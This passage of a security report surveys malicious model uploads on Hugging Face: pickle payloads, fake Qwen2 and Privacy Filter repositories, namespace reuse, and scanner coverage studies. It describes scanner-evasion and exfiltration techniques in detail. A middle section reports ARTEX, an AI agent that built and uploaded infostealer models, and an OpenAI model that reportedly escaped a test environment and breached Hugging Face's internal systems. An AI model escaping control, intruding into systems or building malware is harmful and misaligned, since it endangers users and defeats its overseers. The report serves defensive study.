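ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and the hub removed them in less than 24 hours. The hub also changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. The removal was quick, but that time is counted only from the report, and ReversingLabs does not say when the files were uploaded.

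ReversingLabs says that the uploads look more like a proof of concept than an attack, since neither repository imitated a known model. The compression also suggests this, because a user who tried to load either file normally would have got an error before the payload ran. To run it, the user would have had to unpack the archive by hand and load the pickle inside, and few people would do that for a model whose name is a row of zeros. The technique, which the firm named nullifAI, was still dangerous because someone else could have put a broken pickle in a more convincing upload.

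An ordinary user would have had little chance of recognising these files as malicious. Even someone who ran the payload would then have seen an error about a damaged file and would probably have blamed a bad download.

### A false Qwen2 model, March 2026

Another reverse shell turned up on 30 March 2026, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a personal GitHub page. The repository, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. It contained no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that connected the user's machine to a rented Amazon server in Singapore.

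The upload had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Some of these may have come from automated systems or from people studying the file, so there may have been fewer than 108 victims. The finder reported the upload to Hugging Face and Amazon, and the repository is no longer on the hub. A personal page suggests that the finder is a lone researcher rather than a firm, although the report uses "we".

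This case is stronger evidence against the hub's scanners than the ReversingLabs case, because by 2026 Hugging Face displayed results from several companies' scanners alongside its own. Every scanner either showed "No issue" or was still waiting to run. Hugging Face says such waits last minutes, so a scan still queued after three days is a different kind of failure from a wrong verdict. However, the uploader may have replaced the file shortly before the finder looked, which would have restarted the scans.

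A visitor who knew roughly how big language models are could have spotted the problem without special tools. The hub's file list shows the size of each file, and this one was 10 kilobytes. Even the smallest Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

The account name contains "TestingSpace", so this may have been another experiment. If so, its author was careless to disguise it as a real model and let strangers download it.

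### The ARTEX uploads, November 2026

The attempt to steal is much clearer in a set of uploads from 24 November 2026. JFrog described them the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. Criminals were already using ARTEX. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported on abuse documented by the security company Check Point. Nobody has identified who was directing the agent in November.

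The first upload, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, came from a new account that falsely presented it as a version of Meta's small Llama model. Its files contained an infostealer and no real weights. The uploader had put malicious code in three places, each of which relied on a different mistake by the victim.

| Where the code was | When it would run | What normally prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python files that config.json names in its auto_map entry | The user loads the model with trust_remote_code=True | The option is off by default |
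| Two pickle files with the same payload | The user loads either one without restrictions | weights_only, the default since PyTorch 2.6 |
| The chat template | A program processes the template without isolating it from Python | Transformers processes templates in a sandbox |

The chat template was written to break out of the template language and run Python directly, whereas the ones Düzgün found could only add text. Transformers blocks this, but ThreatRoundup notes that a server that processes templates with the plain version of Jinja does not. A company could therefore be exposed through its server software even if it never allowed custom code or opened a pickle.

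The payload collected the program's environment variables. On Linux, it also read those of the first process in the container, the isolated environment where a server usually runs a model. It looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of containers, and recorded details of the machine and its graphics processors.

The payload then uploaded everything it had stolen to Hugging Face, using a write token it contained to save the data as a new file in one of the attacker's own repositories. The attacker therefore did not need a separate server. A company that watches its network for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen only traffic to a site its machines use every day. ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from the hub but blocking them from uploading to it.

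The agent first ran the payload fourteen seconds after the upload, as a test on the same machine that had made it. The infostealer worked as designed and published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. This material showed that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 through a company that resells access to OpenAI's models, and that it was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that hide where traffic comes from.

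The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loading program handles tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a model. Five hours after the first upload, it published a second malicious model, mistral-7b-utterance, under a new account name. This model had no weights files, so there was no pickle to scan. Its payload was in the Python code and searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform.

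Hugging Face displayed no warning for the second model, which fits its scanners' weak coverage of ordinary Python scripts. The account's Python files had names such as modeling_evil.py and configuration_evil.py, which would have given anyone who opened the file list good reason to stop.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the day they were created. Only two of them were malicious models. Nine were the tokenizer tests, and the other two were meant to store stolen data, though JFrog found no data from a real victim in either.

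JFrog found the models. By this time Hugging Face was displaying JFrog's scan results, so the firm was no longer an outsider. Its scanner looks for pickle files like those in the first model. The second model came from the same account, so JFrog presumably found it by following the account rather than by scanning the file. Without the keys and task list that the attacker leaked by mistake, the researchers would have had a malicious model from an anonymous account and much less reason to connect it with ARTEX.

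The second model's name may also have been a trap. The model-hosting service Featherless has a catalogue page, *mistral-7b-utterance* (2026), for a conversational model with the same name and the same account name, akashdutta1030. The page gives a publication date of 4 March, more than eight months before the attack. One plausible explanation is that the original owner had given up the account name and the attacker took it, a method Zhao and colleagues had warned about. In that case, any system that still loaded the model by name would have fetched the attacker's files. No published account confirms this, and the attacker may have obtained the name another way.

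### The malicious dataset of July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face was the victim of a malicious upload, which it detected itself. The upload was a dataset, a collection of training or test data, which the hub hosts alongside models. The hub's servers process datasets automatically after upload, so this one could do damage without any user downloading it.

华尔街见闻's *一个周末，AI黑掉了AI！这剧情太科幻了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in that processing. A loader ran code supplied with a dataset, and the server carried out template instructions that the attacker could insert into the dataset's configuration. These weaknesses resemble trust_remote_code and the malicious chat template, except that the code ran on the hub's machines. The intruder then obtained passwords and moved into other internal systems, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent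 behind internal breach* (2026) also reports. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment, and dates its recorded actions from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own security monitoring. The company's servers record more program activity than people can read, and a language model sorts these records for signs of trouble. According to 华尔街见闻, several such signs together exposed the attack. In the published accounts, the discovery came from this monitoring, not from the scanners that check uploaded files.

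Anyone might have opened the dataset and become suspicious of its configuration, but only Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers afterwards. With most malicious models, the payload runs on a customer's machine, where the company has no monitoring, so it has to judge the file from its contents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that platforms like its own must now treat uploaded data and models as a primary route of attack.

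HiddenLayer, an outside firm, later examined repositories connected with the agent by listing them as any visitor's software could. It found working records from earlier runs, along with passwords and internal Hugging Face settings. This supports the looser version of the many-eyes argument, although HiddenLayer's experts arrived after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

### The uploads that nobody reported

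A good incident report can prove that a malicious file was on the hub. ReversingLabs published the fingerprints of the files it reported, so other researchers with copies can check that theirs match. JFrog published goober2's code, so anyone who knows Python can see what it does. These reports usually also identify who found the file, because that person or company wrote the report.

Incident reports cannot show how many malicious files went unnoticed, because a file that nobody recognises never becomes a case. The few known examples of missed files come from people who planted them and then disclosed it. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not detect it. The file used a dangerous function, which the firm keeps secret, to replace the model the user had requested with another from the internet. In 2024, JFrog planted a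 model called m3e_biased, which reached its payload through runpy, a standard Python module for running other code. The hub showed no warning. These two tests show that malicious files can be missed, but they do not measure how often that happens.

The published cases are probably skewed as well. JFrog and ReversingLabs both end their accounts by recommending their own products, and a file that got past the hub's scanners is a better advertisement than one the hub flagged within minutes. Incident reports may therefore make the hub's scanners look worse than they are on ordinary malware. They may also over-represent reverse shells and other payloads that an analyst recognises at a glance, compared with quieter ones that resemble a model's normal behaviour.

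## Incident reports: repositories that imitate known publishers

A malicious file does no harm until someone loads or runs it, so attackers often use names that people already trust. In 2026 security firms described two large campaigns of this kind. One copied an OpenAI model, and the other offered supposed versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.

### How an upload passes for someone else's

Typosquatting is an old problem on software registries. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting it, cites a count of more than 250 packages imitating popular JavaScript packages as of 2024. It also cites earlier research in which one such package got hundreds of downloads.

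A model's full name on Hugging Face includes the account that published it, so an imitator can reuse the model's exact name under a different account. Someone who searches for the model may find both versions and has to know which account is the real one. On PyPI, a package has a one-part name, such as requests, so an imitator has to change at least one character.

An account name can also mislead people by differing from the real one by a single letter, as "EleuterAI" did from the research group EleutherAI. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that attackers also register names that match a known organisation exactly. Since two accounts can't share a name, this works only if the organisation has never joined the hub or has given up its account.

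People who fine-tune a model or convert it to another format usually include the original name in the new one so that others can find it. Many honest uploads on the hub therefore have names that resemble those of famous models, and a familiar name is not suspicious in itself.

The rest of the imitation takes little work. A model card is a public text file, so an attacker can copy it in seconds, along with its links to the real publisher's documents. Visitors may also judge a repository by its downloads, likes and place on the hub's trending list. An attacker can run a script that downloads the same file repeatedly, and can buy accounts or create them in bulk to "like" the repository. If that pushes the repository onto the trending list, real people will find it there.

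### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) gives its name on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which then ranked high on the site's trending list.

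The account name, Open-OSS, may have been meant to recall gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier family of open-weight models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The main change was in the instructions, which told visitors to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

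HiddenLayer traced what happened next on a Windows machine:

1. The loader script ran some decoy code. It set up a dummy model and an invented dataset, and printed what looked like the progress of a training run.
2. The script called a function named _verify_checksum_integrity. A checksum test normally confirms that a file has arrived undamaged. This function instead turned off the security checks on web connections, decoded a disguised address, and fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing short pieces of data.
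3. The script passed the command to PowerShell in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS this step failed, and the script suppressed the error.
4. The command downloaded a second script from a domain whose name imitated a service for analysing cryptocurrency transactions.
5. The second script obtained administrator rights, downloaded the infostealer under a random name, and set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore it. It then started the infostealer through a scheduled task with a name like that of the Edge browser's updater, and deleted the task seconds later.
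6. The infostealer copied saved passwords and session cookies from web browsers, Discord login data, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files. It also took screenshots, and sent everything to the attacker's server.

The malware did not set itself up to start again after a reboot. It needed to run only once, because stolen session cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login check. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows to erase the machine before logging in to anything from it.

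None of the protections around model loading applied, because the user ran the script by hand. The script fetched its command from outside the hub, so the attacker could change the payload without changing any file on the hub or leaving a trace in the Git history.

HiddenLayer does not report what the hub's scanners showed for this repository. The scanners may well have shown nothing, because they cover ordinary Python scripts poorly.

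A person had more clues. The script was readable text, so a programmer who opened it could have wondered why a checksum test needed PowerShell. Someone who knew that OpenAI publishes under the name "openai" could have stopped sooner. On most machines, Windows would also have asked the user to approve administrator rights, though people who have just started an installation script may expect that and click "yes".

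#### The likes and the downloads

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and its evidence about the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people sometimes choose such names, but it would be very strange for 98.5% of the people who liked a model to do so.

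The argument that the download count was inflated depends more on plausibility. The total averages nearly four downloads a second over 18 hours, for a model from an account that was not OpenAI's. If all the accounts with generated names were fake, at most ten real people liked the model. That seems too few for a quarter of a million genuine downloads, even though most people who download a model never click "like".

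Nobody has published a count of victims. The number must be far below 244,000, since the malware affected only people who ran the script on Windows. But the fake figures put the repository on that day's trending list, where some real users probably saw it.

HiddenLayer noticed that some of the fake accounts followed another account, anthfu. In its own records of activity on the hub, it found six more repositories under that account with a nearly identical loader. One was named simply DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The others had names like those hobbyists give their converted and merged models, such as supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2.

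All six had been on the hub since 24 April, thirteen days before HiddenLayer identified the Privacy Filter copy. They fetched their commands from the same JSON Keeper page, so the attacker could change what every loader did by editing it. HiddenLayer published different hashes for the two versions of loader.py, so a lookup of the April file's hash would not have detected the May version.

The attacker's identity is less clear. On 26 April the domain that delivered the infostealer also delivered a different program, which contacted a server known from an earlier attack on NPM users. The Hacker News says the earlier attack installed ValleyRAT, a remote-control program that researchers attribute exclusively to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns only "possibly linked". That caution seems right, because separate criminals can rent the same servers.

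#### Discovery and removal

HiddenLayer seems to have warned the public before Hugging Face acted. The first version of HiddenLayer's post describes the repository in the present tense and mentions a report to the hub's security team. By early 8 May, the firm had updated the post to say the repository had been removed. The removal therefore came within about a day of the discovery.

Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News mentions a user warning on the repository's discussion page. This is weak evidence that there was none, because both were writing about how the malware worked and could easily have left out a visitor's comment. HiddenLayer is the only finder either of them names, but an ordinary user may have been suspicious first.

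The question matters more here than for most uploads, because hardly anyone visits the typical repository and it proves little if no visitor raises an alarm. This repository was at the top of the trending list, its script was readable, and anyone could compare its account name with OpenAI's. If ordinary users catch malicious uploads anywhere, they should do so here.

### The false Qwen2 models of autumn 2026

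The second campaign lasted longer. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security. Starting in September 2026, an attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories presented as small test versions of Qwen2.

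The two accounts that Antipov names, MENXIANGYU and htt0118, look nothing like Alibaba's. The attacker copied the model's name but not the publisher's. The hub already had so many models derived from Qwen that another unofficial version would not have stood out.

The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, particularly those running models through the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The uploads relied on users switching on the trust_remote_code option, which let the attacker's Python code run before any model loaded, so the attack needed no flaw in the software.

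The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed miners that other attackers had installed. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the machine, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have ended the attacker's access.

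By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, out of a little over 32,000 for the whole campaign. The other 30 repositories averaged about 120 each. Pluto warned against treating downloads as a count of infected servers. One server may fetch a model many times, and users who left trust_remote_code off would not have run the script.

The attacker's earnings are a better sign that some servers were infected. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also watched nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. They thought an administrator might have intervened.

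If so, that administrator is the closest this case has to an ordinary user who caught the malware. A cryptominer keeps expensive processors busy, and the people who run a cluster usually monitor processor use. An infostealer that finishes in minutes is much harder to notice. But no public report from the administrator is known, and someone who stops a strange process may not find out which model started it.

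#### The backup files and the second wave

Pluto found the first group of repositories because the attacker had mistakenly left backup files in a test account. Outsiders could see the files, as they could see the ARTEX agent's leaked keys a month later. Both discoveries support the looser version of the many-eyes argument, that openness lets specialists look. But both depended on the attackers being careless, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden longer.

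The hub's own checks did not flag qwen2-tiny, which was downloaded tens of thousands of times. According to Antipov, the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. The second ARTEX model passed without a warning for the same reason.

Like the fake Qwen2 model in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the repository had no weights, which a visitor could have seen from the file list. But someone who loads a small test model from a command line has little reason to open that list.

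After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts connected with the first wave. Antipov doesn't say who complained, though Pluto seems most likely. A few days later, 19 new repositories appeared. If the total of 31 includes them, the first wave had only 12. The attacker later published a version with a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server.

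When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from the account htt0118 was still available. Removing accounts had delayed the attacker by a few days. New accounts are easy to open, so a hub that acts only on reports relies on somebody finding each new batch.

Pluto thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The code contained comments in simplified Chinese, the control servers were on Alibaba's cloud service, and the hours of activity were consistent with a Chinese-speaking attacker. Nobody has identified the person or group.

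### Why imitations are hard to count

Two campaigns are too few to show how common imitation is. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in a conference paper, *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*.

Researchers can measure imitation by comparing the names of all models with those of the most popular ones, then inspecting the close matches. In a hypothetical search of a million models, suppose 1,500 have names similar to those of the 100 most downloaded, and inspection finds something harmful in a tenth of those. That makes 150 harmful imitations, or about 1 in 6,700 models.

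Comparing repositories with only the 100 most downloaded models would probably produce too low a count, because attackers also copy new releases. OpenAI's Privacy Filter was only weeks old when Open-OSS copied it, so the real model could easily have been missing from a list based on past downloads.

The figure of 1 in 6,700 also wouldn't describe the risk to a particular user, because people don't pick models at random. Attackers aim imitations at people looking for a popular model, which raises the risk for those people.

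The other 1,350 similar names in the example belong to harmless models. If a hub put a warning on every model whose name resembled a famous one, it would be wrong nine times out of ten and would mostly accuse people who had published honest variations. The real proportion may be different, but the more honest variations there are, the less a user or a scanner can learn from a name alone. *TypoSmart* mainly addresses false alarms of this kind and claims a low rate of them in its subtitle.

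### Names that their owners have given up

A search for similar names also misses imitations with exactly the same name as the original. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload different files under the old model's name. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

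The change is easier or harder to notice depending on what the publisher did before leaving. If the publisher only deleted the account, the model disappears with it. Programs that load the model by name start to fail, which gives their owners a chance to notice. If an attacker then recreates the model, the programs work again but load the attacker's files.

A publisher may transfer a model to another account, for example when one company buys another and takes over its models. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. But if the old account is later deleted, an attacker can register its name and put a model at the old address. The redirect then stops working, and every program that still uses the old name gets the attacker's model without any error.

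Unit 42 tested this on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face. One of them, Google's Vertex AI, lets customers choose a model from the hub and run it on Google's machines. The researchers found several models on offer whose publishers no longer had an account on the hub. They registered one of the abandoned names, recreated the model and added a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the reverse shell gave them access to the container that ran it, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

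The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine running the model. This could have been a first step into a customer's wider Azure system. They also found vulnerable names on Kaggle, a Google-owned service that lists thousands of models from Hugging Face. A customer of such a service could therefore run an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

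The researchers removed each backdoor after the demonstration. Until then, anyone else who deployed the model under that name would presumably have connected their machine to Unit 42's servers. JFrog criticised the uploader of goober2 for creating a similar risk, although Unit 42 explained what it had done and reported it to the companies.

Unit 42 then searched GitHub for programs that load Hugging Face models by name. It found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to names anyone could claim. The names appeared in places programmers rarely review, such as default settings and example notebooks.

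Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks daily for models whose publishers are no longer on the hub, so that customers can't deploy them on Vertex AI. Unit 42 says anyone who loads a model by name alone is still at risk. It mainly advises adding a specific commit's identifier to the loading command. An attacker who recreates a repository can copy its name but can't easily give different files the old commit's identifier, so the command should fail instead of fetching the new files. For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends keeping a checked copy of the model in private storage.

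These were demonstrations, and Unit 42 does not describe any criminal use of the method. The second ARTEX upload may be a case of it, which would mean the method went from demonstration to criminal use within two years.

An ordinary user would struggle to detect this kind of imitation, because the name is correct and the user may have relied on the model for years. Unit 42 found the vulnerable names by checking long lists of models against the accounts that still existed. A research team can do this easily with a script, but an ordinary user wouldn't do it before loading a model.

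### Verified accounts

A hub could confirm who runs an account and show a mark on the account's page. Such a mark helps most against a direct copy of a company's release. Open-OSS could not have shown that it belonged to OpenAI, so a visitor who compared the two pages would have seen the mark only on OpenAI's.

A verification mark helps less when the imitation poses as a hobbyist's work. Most accounts have no mark, including those of many individuals who publish honest models. Visitors therefore wouldn't expect one on a converted DeepSeek model from anthfu or a tiny version of Qwen2 from MENXIANGYU, and couldn't use its absence to spot an imitation.

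An attacker who gets a verified account's access token can also publish a malicious file from that account, and the verification mark would make the upload more convincing.

Vertex AI put a green check mark beside some Hugging Face models to show that Google had verified that they could run on its service. Before Google began its daily checks, Unit 42 found models that still counted as verified after their publishers had deleted their accounts. The mark didn't show who now controlled the publisher's name, but a customer could easily have taken it for a sign that the model was safe.

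When a new owner takes over an abandoned name, the people most at risk are those whose programs already load the model by that name. The new owner should not inherit the old owner's mark, so a careful visitor might notice that it is gone, but these people have no reason to visit the page again.

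## What searches of whole hubs have found

Incident reports cover only uploads that somebody noticed. To learn how common malicious models are, researchers have to check large numbers of repositories, including those nobody has complained about. Three academic teams and a lone researcher did this on Hugging Face between 2024 and 2026. Their results range from about one malicious model in 900 to one in 45,000, largely because they counted different things.

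### The hub in 2024

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug, their scanner that traces data through a model's code, for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group. They left out models whose owners restrict access, about 7% of the total, and scanned the other 705,991 along with 176,386 datasets. They identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. JFrog had reported around 100 malicious models from a separate search a few months earlier, though the two searches may have found many of the same files.

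Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 were Keras models with a harmful Lambda layer. A Lambda layer was a much better reason for suspicion than a pickle file. MalHug found only 72 Lambda layers on the whole hub, so at least a fifth were malicious. More than 360,000 models used pickle-based formats, and only about 1 in 4,800 of those was malicious.

Ten of the malicious models came from star23, the account possibly related to the uploader of goober2. They contained similar reverse-shell code, with addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the uploader was using relays. The model pages said "for research use" and warned visitors not to download the files, but the payloads worked. Users had reported one star23 model to Hugging Face, perhaps partly because visitors could read the warning without any technical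 skill.

The malicious dataset scripts look more like ordinary crime. One, in a repository called Besthpz/best, closed the Chrome browser, copied its saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Another sent the attacker the user's name, details of the machine and a list of running programs. At the time, Hugging Face's datasets library ran loading scripts by default, and the company planned to require users' consent first. Of the 6,578 datasets with a loading script, about 1 in 730 had a malicious one, a far higher rate than for models.

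The 91 models are not 91 attacks, because the count includes researchers' proofs of concept.

Zhao and colleagues also found that malicious models were most common among uploads from the first half of 2024, and suggested that attackers were becoming more active or more skilled. A snapshot is poor evidence for that, because uploaders and the hub delete malicious models over time, so a collection made in July 2024 will be missing more of the old ones than the new ones.

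Most of MalHug's initial alarms were harmless uses of getattr, including 3,775 in models. The other risky functions in the published list for pickle files, such as exec, eval and os.system, appeared only 78 times in total. That is close to the number of malicious pickle-type models, 76, which suggests that most of the real malware used these rarer functions, though the two counts need not match because one model can use several of them.

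MalHug did not examine chat templates or the Python files that come with some models. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of risky functions may be incomplete. They found no code disguised to defeat analysis, but their search cannot show whether nobody was disguising code yet or the scanner missed it.

#### What the hub's scanner labelled

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined the coverage of the hub's own scanner. They downloaded the 4,023 most popular repositories as of March 2024, which contained 22,834 model files. Of these, 13,466 (59%) used formats they class as unsafe. The hub's scanner had labeled 5,137 (38%) of those files.

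That figure measures which kinds of file the scanner looked at, not the share of malware it caught, and nearly all the files without a label were presumably harmless. More than half of them were NumPy and ONNX files, two formats that Zhao and colleagues consider safe. The scanner was built to check pickle-based files, and by the published counts it labelled 5,137 of those 8,609 files, or about 60%. Casey and colleagues explain the unlabelled files mainly by saying that the scanner covers only pickle, but that cannot be why about 3,500 pickle-based files had no label.

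The team also tried to add a harmless payload to its own copies of the files, and succeeded with 96% of the 10,528 it attempted. This confirms that an attacker could turn almost any popular model in these formats into malware, but the test didn't measure how many people had done so.

Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, and manual review confirmed 14 as malicious. The other 72 had only opened and closed a connection from the machine to itself.

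Nine of the 14 contained the same reverse shell with different addresses. It matches the code that Zhao and colleagues published from a star23 model, so the two teams probably counted some of the same uploads. The other five did little harm. Three opened a web page and then erased a trace of having done so, and two of these included a comment about being "extra sneaky". One listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The hub had flagged the one reverse shell that the team looked up, but only for using exec, which many visitors would not recognise as a sign of an attack.

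To check for misses, the team inspected 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing malicious. But with a sample that size, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 130. That would be about 100 of the 12,973 models, many more than the 14 the team found.

### New uploads in spring 2026

Ali and Case searched only recent uploads. They ran ModelShield, which loads each model and monitors what it does, on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

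Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real malware. One is the fake Qwen2 model whose reverse shell contacted a server in Singapore. Ali and Case, an academic team, found this upload during their search, although the report on a personal GitHub page looked like the work of a lone researcher. The repository had 108 downloads over three days. They say the file could have passed the hub's scanners in that time because the uploader had packed it in an old PyTorch format based on TAR archives, which Picklescan does not unpack. Other researchers had already shown in tests that this format gets past scanners, but Ali and Case know of no earlier real upload that used it. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days of their report.

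The second was cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, which was presented as LoRA weights, a small add-on that adapts an existing model. When loaded, it collected the machine's user list, system details and environment variables and sent them to outside servers. Nobody had downloaded it in its first three days. The hub's scanner had flagged this one, and the researchers reported it, but it was still available in September. This fits Hugging Face's general practice of warning users about a file without blocking it.

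#### Uploads that announce what they are

Most of the others were barely disguised. Of the 41 repositories, 33 have "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names. An account called hacnho uploaded nine of them in what looks like a series, each with a different function that a scanner might have missed. Three more accounts uploaded 13 between them. The account owners were probably testing scanners, perhaps for the rewards that Protect AI pays for new flaws.

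When ModelShield found these 41 uploads, 35 had no downloads, and the whole group had 424. The most downloaded, with 192, was labeled a proof of concept in its name. Ordinary users can't catch a malicious model that none of them has opened, so most of these uploads provide little evidence about whether the community was watching.

Ali and Case found no malicious models among the 40,000 they scanned on ModelScope and Kaggle, but these hubs are probably less safe than that result suggests. At Hugging Face's overall rate, the scan should have found about 16, so finding none is unlikely to be chance. But nearly all the models counted in that rate are proofs of concept. Counting only the two cases of real malware, the expected number on the other hubs falls to less than one, and a search would find none about half the time. The difference probably arises because people who test scanners do it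 on Hugging Face. Real attackers also use ModelScope, which removed accounts connected with the false Qwen2 campaign that autumn.

#### How many the existing scanners caught

Ali and Case ran four other scanners on the 41 models. All four inspect files without running them.

| Scanner | Caught, out of 41 | Share | Main reason for misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% | Dangerous functions missing from its list, and compressed files it cannot open |
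| Picklescan | 23 | 56% | The same |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% | Cannot read several kinds of archive |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% | Froze on three files |

ModelScan's and Picklescan's lists are missing some functions that can make a victim's machine contact an attacker, such as those for sending email and transferring files. But the table is a harsh test of both scanners, because it includes files that people built to defeat a scanner. Eleven of the repositories have "modelscan" in their names, and most of those are described as bypassing it.

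ModelShield detected all 41 models in this group, but that doesn't measure how well it works, because the group consists of what ModelShield found. Ali and Case also write that the 41 include models that none of the other tools detected, but their breakdown by format contradicts this. ModelAudit missed only three, all plain pickle files, and Fickling caught every plain pickle file. A hub that ran both of these free tools would have flagged all 41.

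The results displayed on Hugging Face were worse than those of any of the four. By the time of the search, its scanner had fully flagged six of the models and partly flagged a seventh. This is odd because the hub uses Picklescan, which caught 23 when the researchers ran it themselves. They do not explain the difference. The hub may have been running an older version of Picklescan, or the researchers may have counted only one of the several labels the hub can show.

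#### What ModelShield missed

To check their method, Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 of the models and reviewed everything any of them flagged. The scanners flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before the payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

So the true number among the 105,000 was probably higher than 41. If ModelShield catches five in eight malicious models everywhere, the number would be about 66, though eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate. In the same check, a reviewer using the four scanners combined instead would have had to look at about 70 warnings to find one malicious model.

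ModelShield also skips files larger than 5 GB, which excludes the weights of many language models.

The researchers kept the scanner running on Hugging Face until 19 August, checked 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones. Again, they call only two of them real malware. ModelShield found one, antarge/minilm-finetuned, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Most of those downloads were probably automatic, since 126 people are unlikely to have chosen an unknown account's copy of a small text model in its first hour. The other, afdafdfsd/aaaadsdf, posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell.

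### Rigged GGUF models, November 2026

None of these searches could have found a harmful chat template or a program hidden at the end of a GGUF file. Düzgün looked for both on 26 November 2026, in a project called Malspark. The hub had 3.27 million public model repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. The project involved reading 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

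Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The repositories had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The "2400+ Victims" in the write-up's title refers to these downloads, but according to the text, the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

#### The Mir2k models

On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have wanted pages ready for when people began searching for those names.

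The other two offered language models without their usual refusals. Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF had 1,488 downloads and Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF had 458, according to ThreatRoundup. Both files had a Windows trojan called ollie hidden after the weights. Their chat templates were clean at first, so the trojan could not start, and a visitor who read the template would have found nothing wrong.

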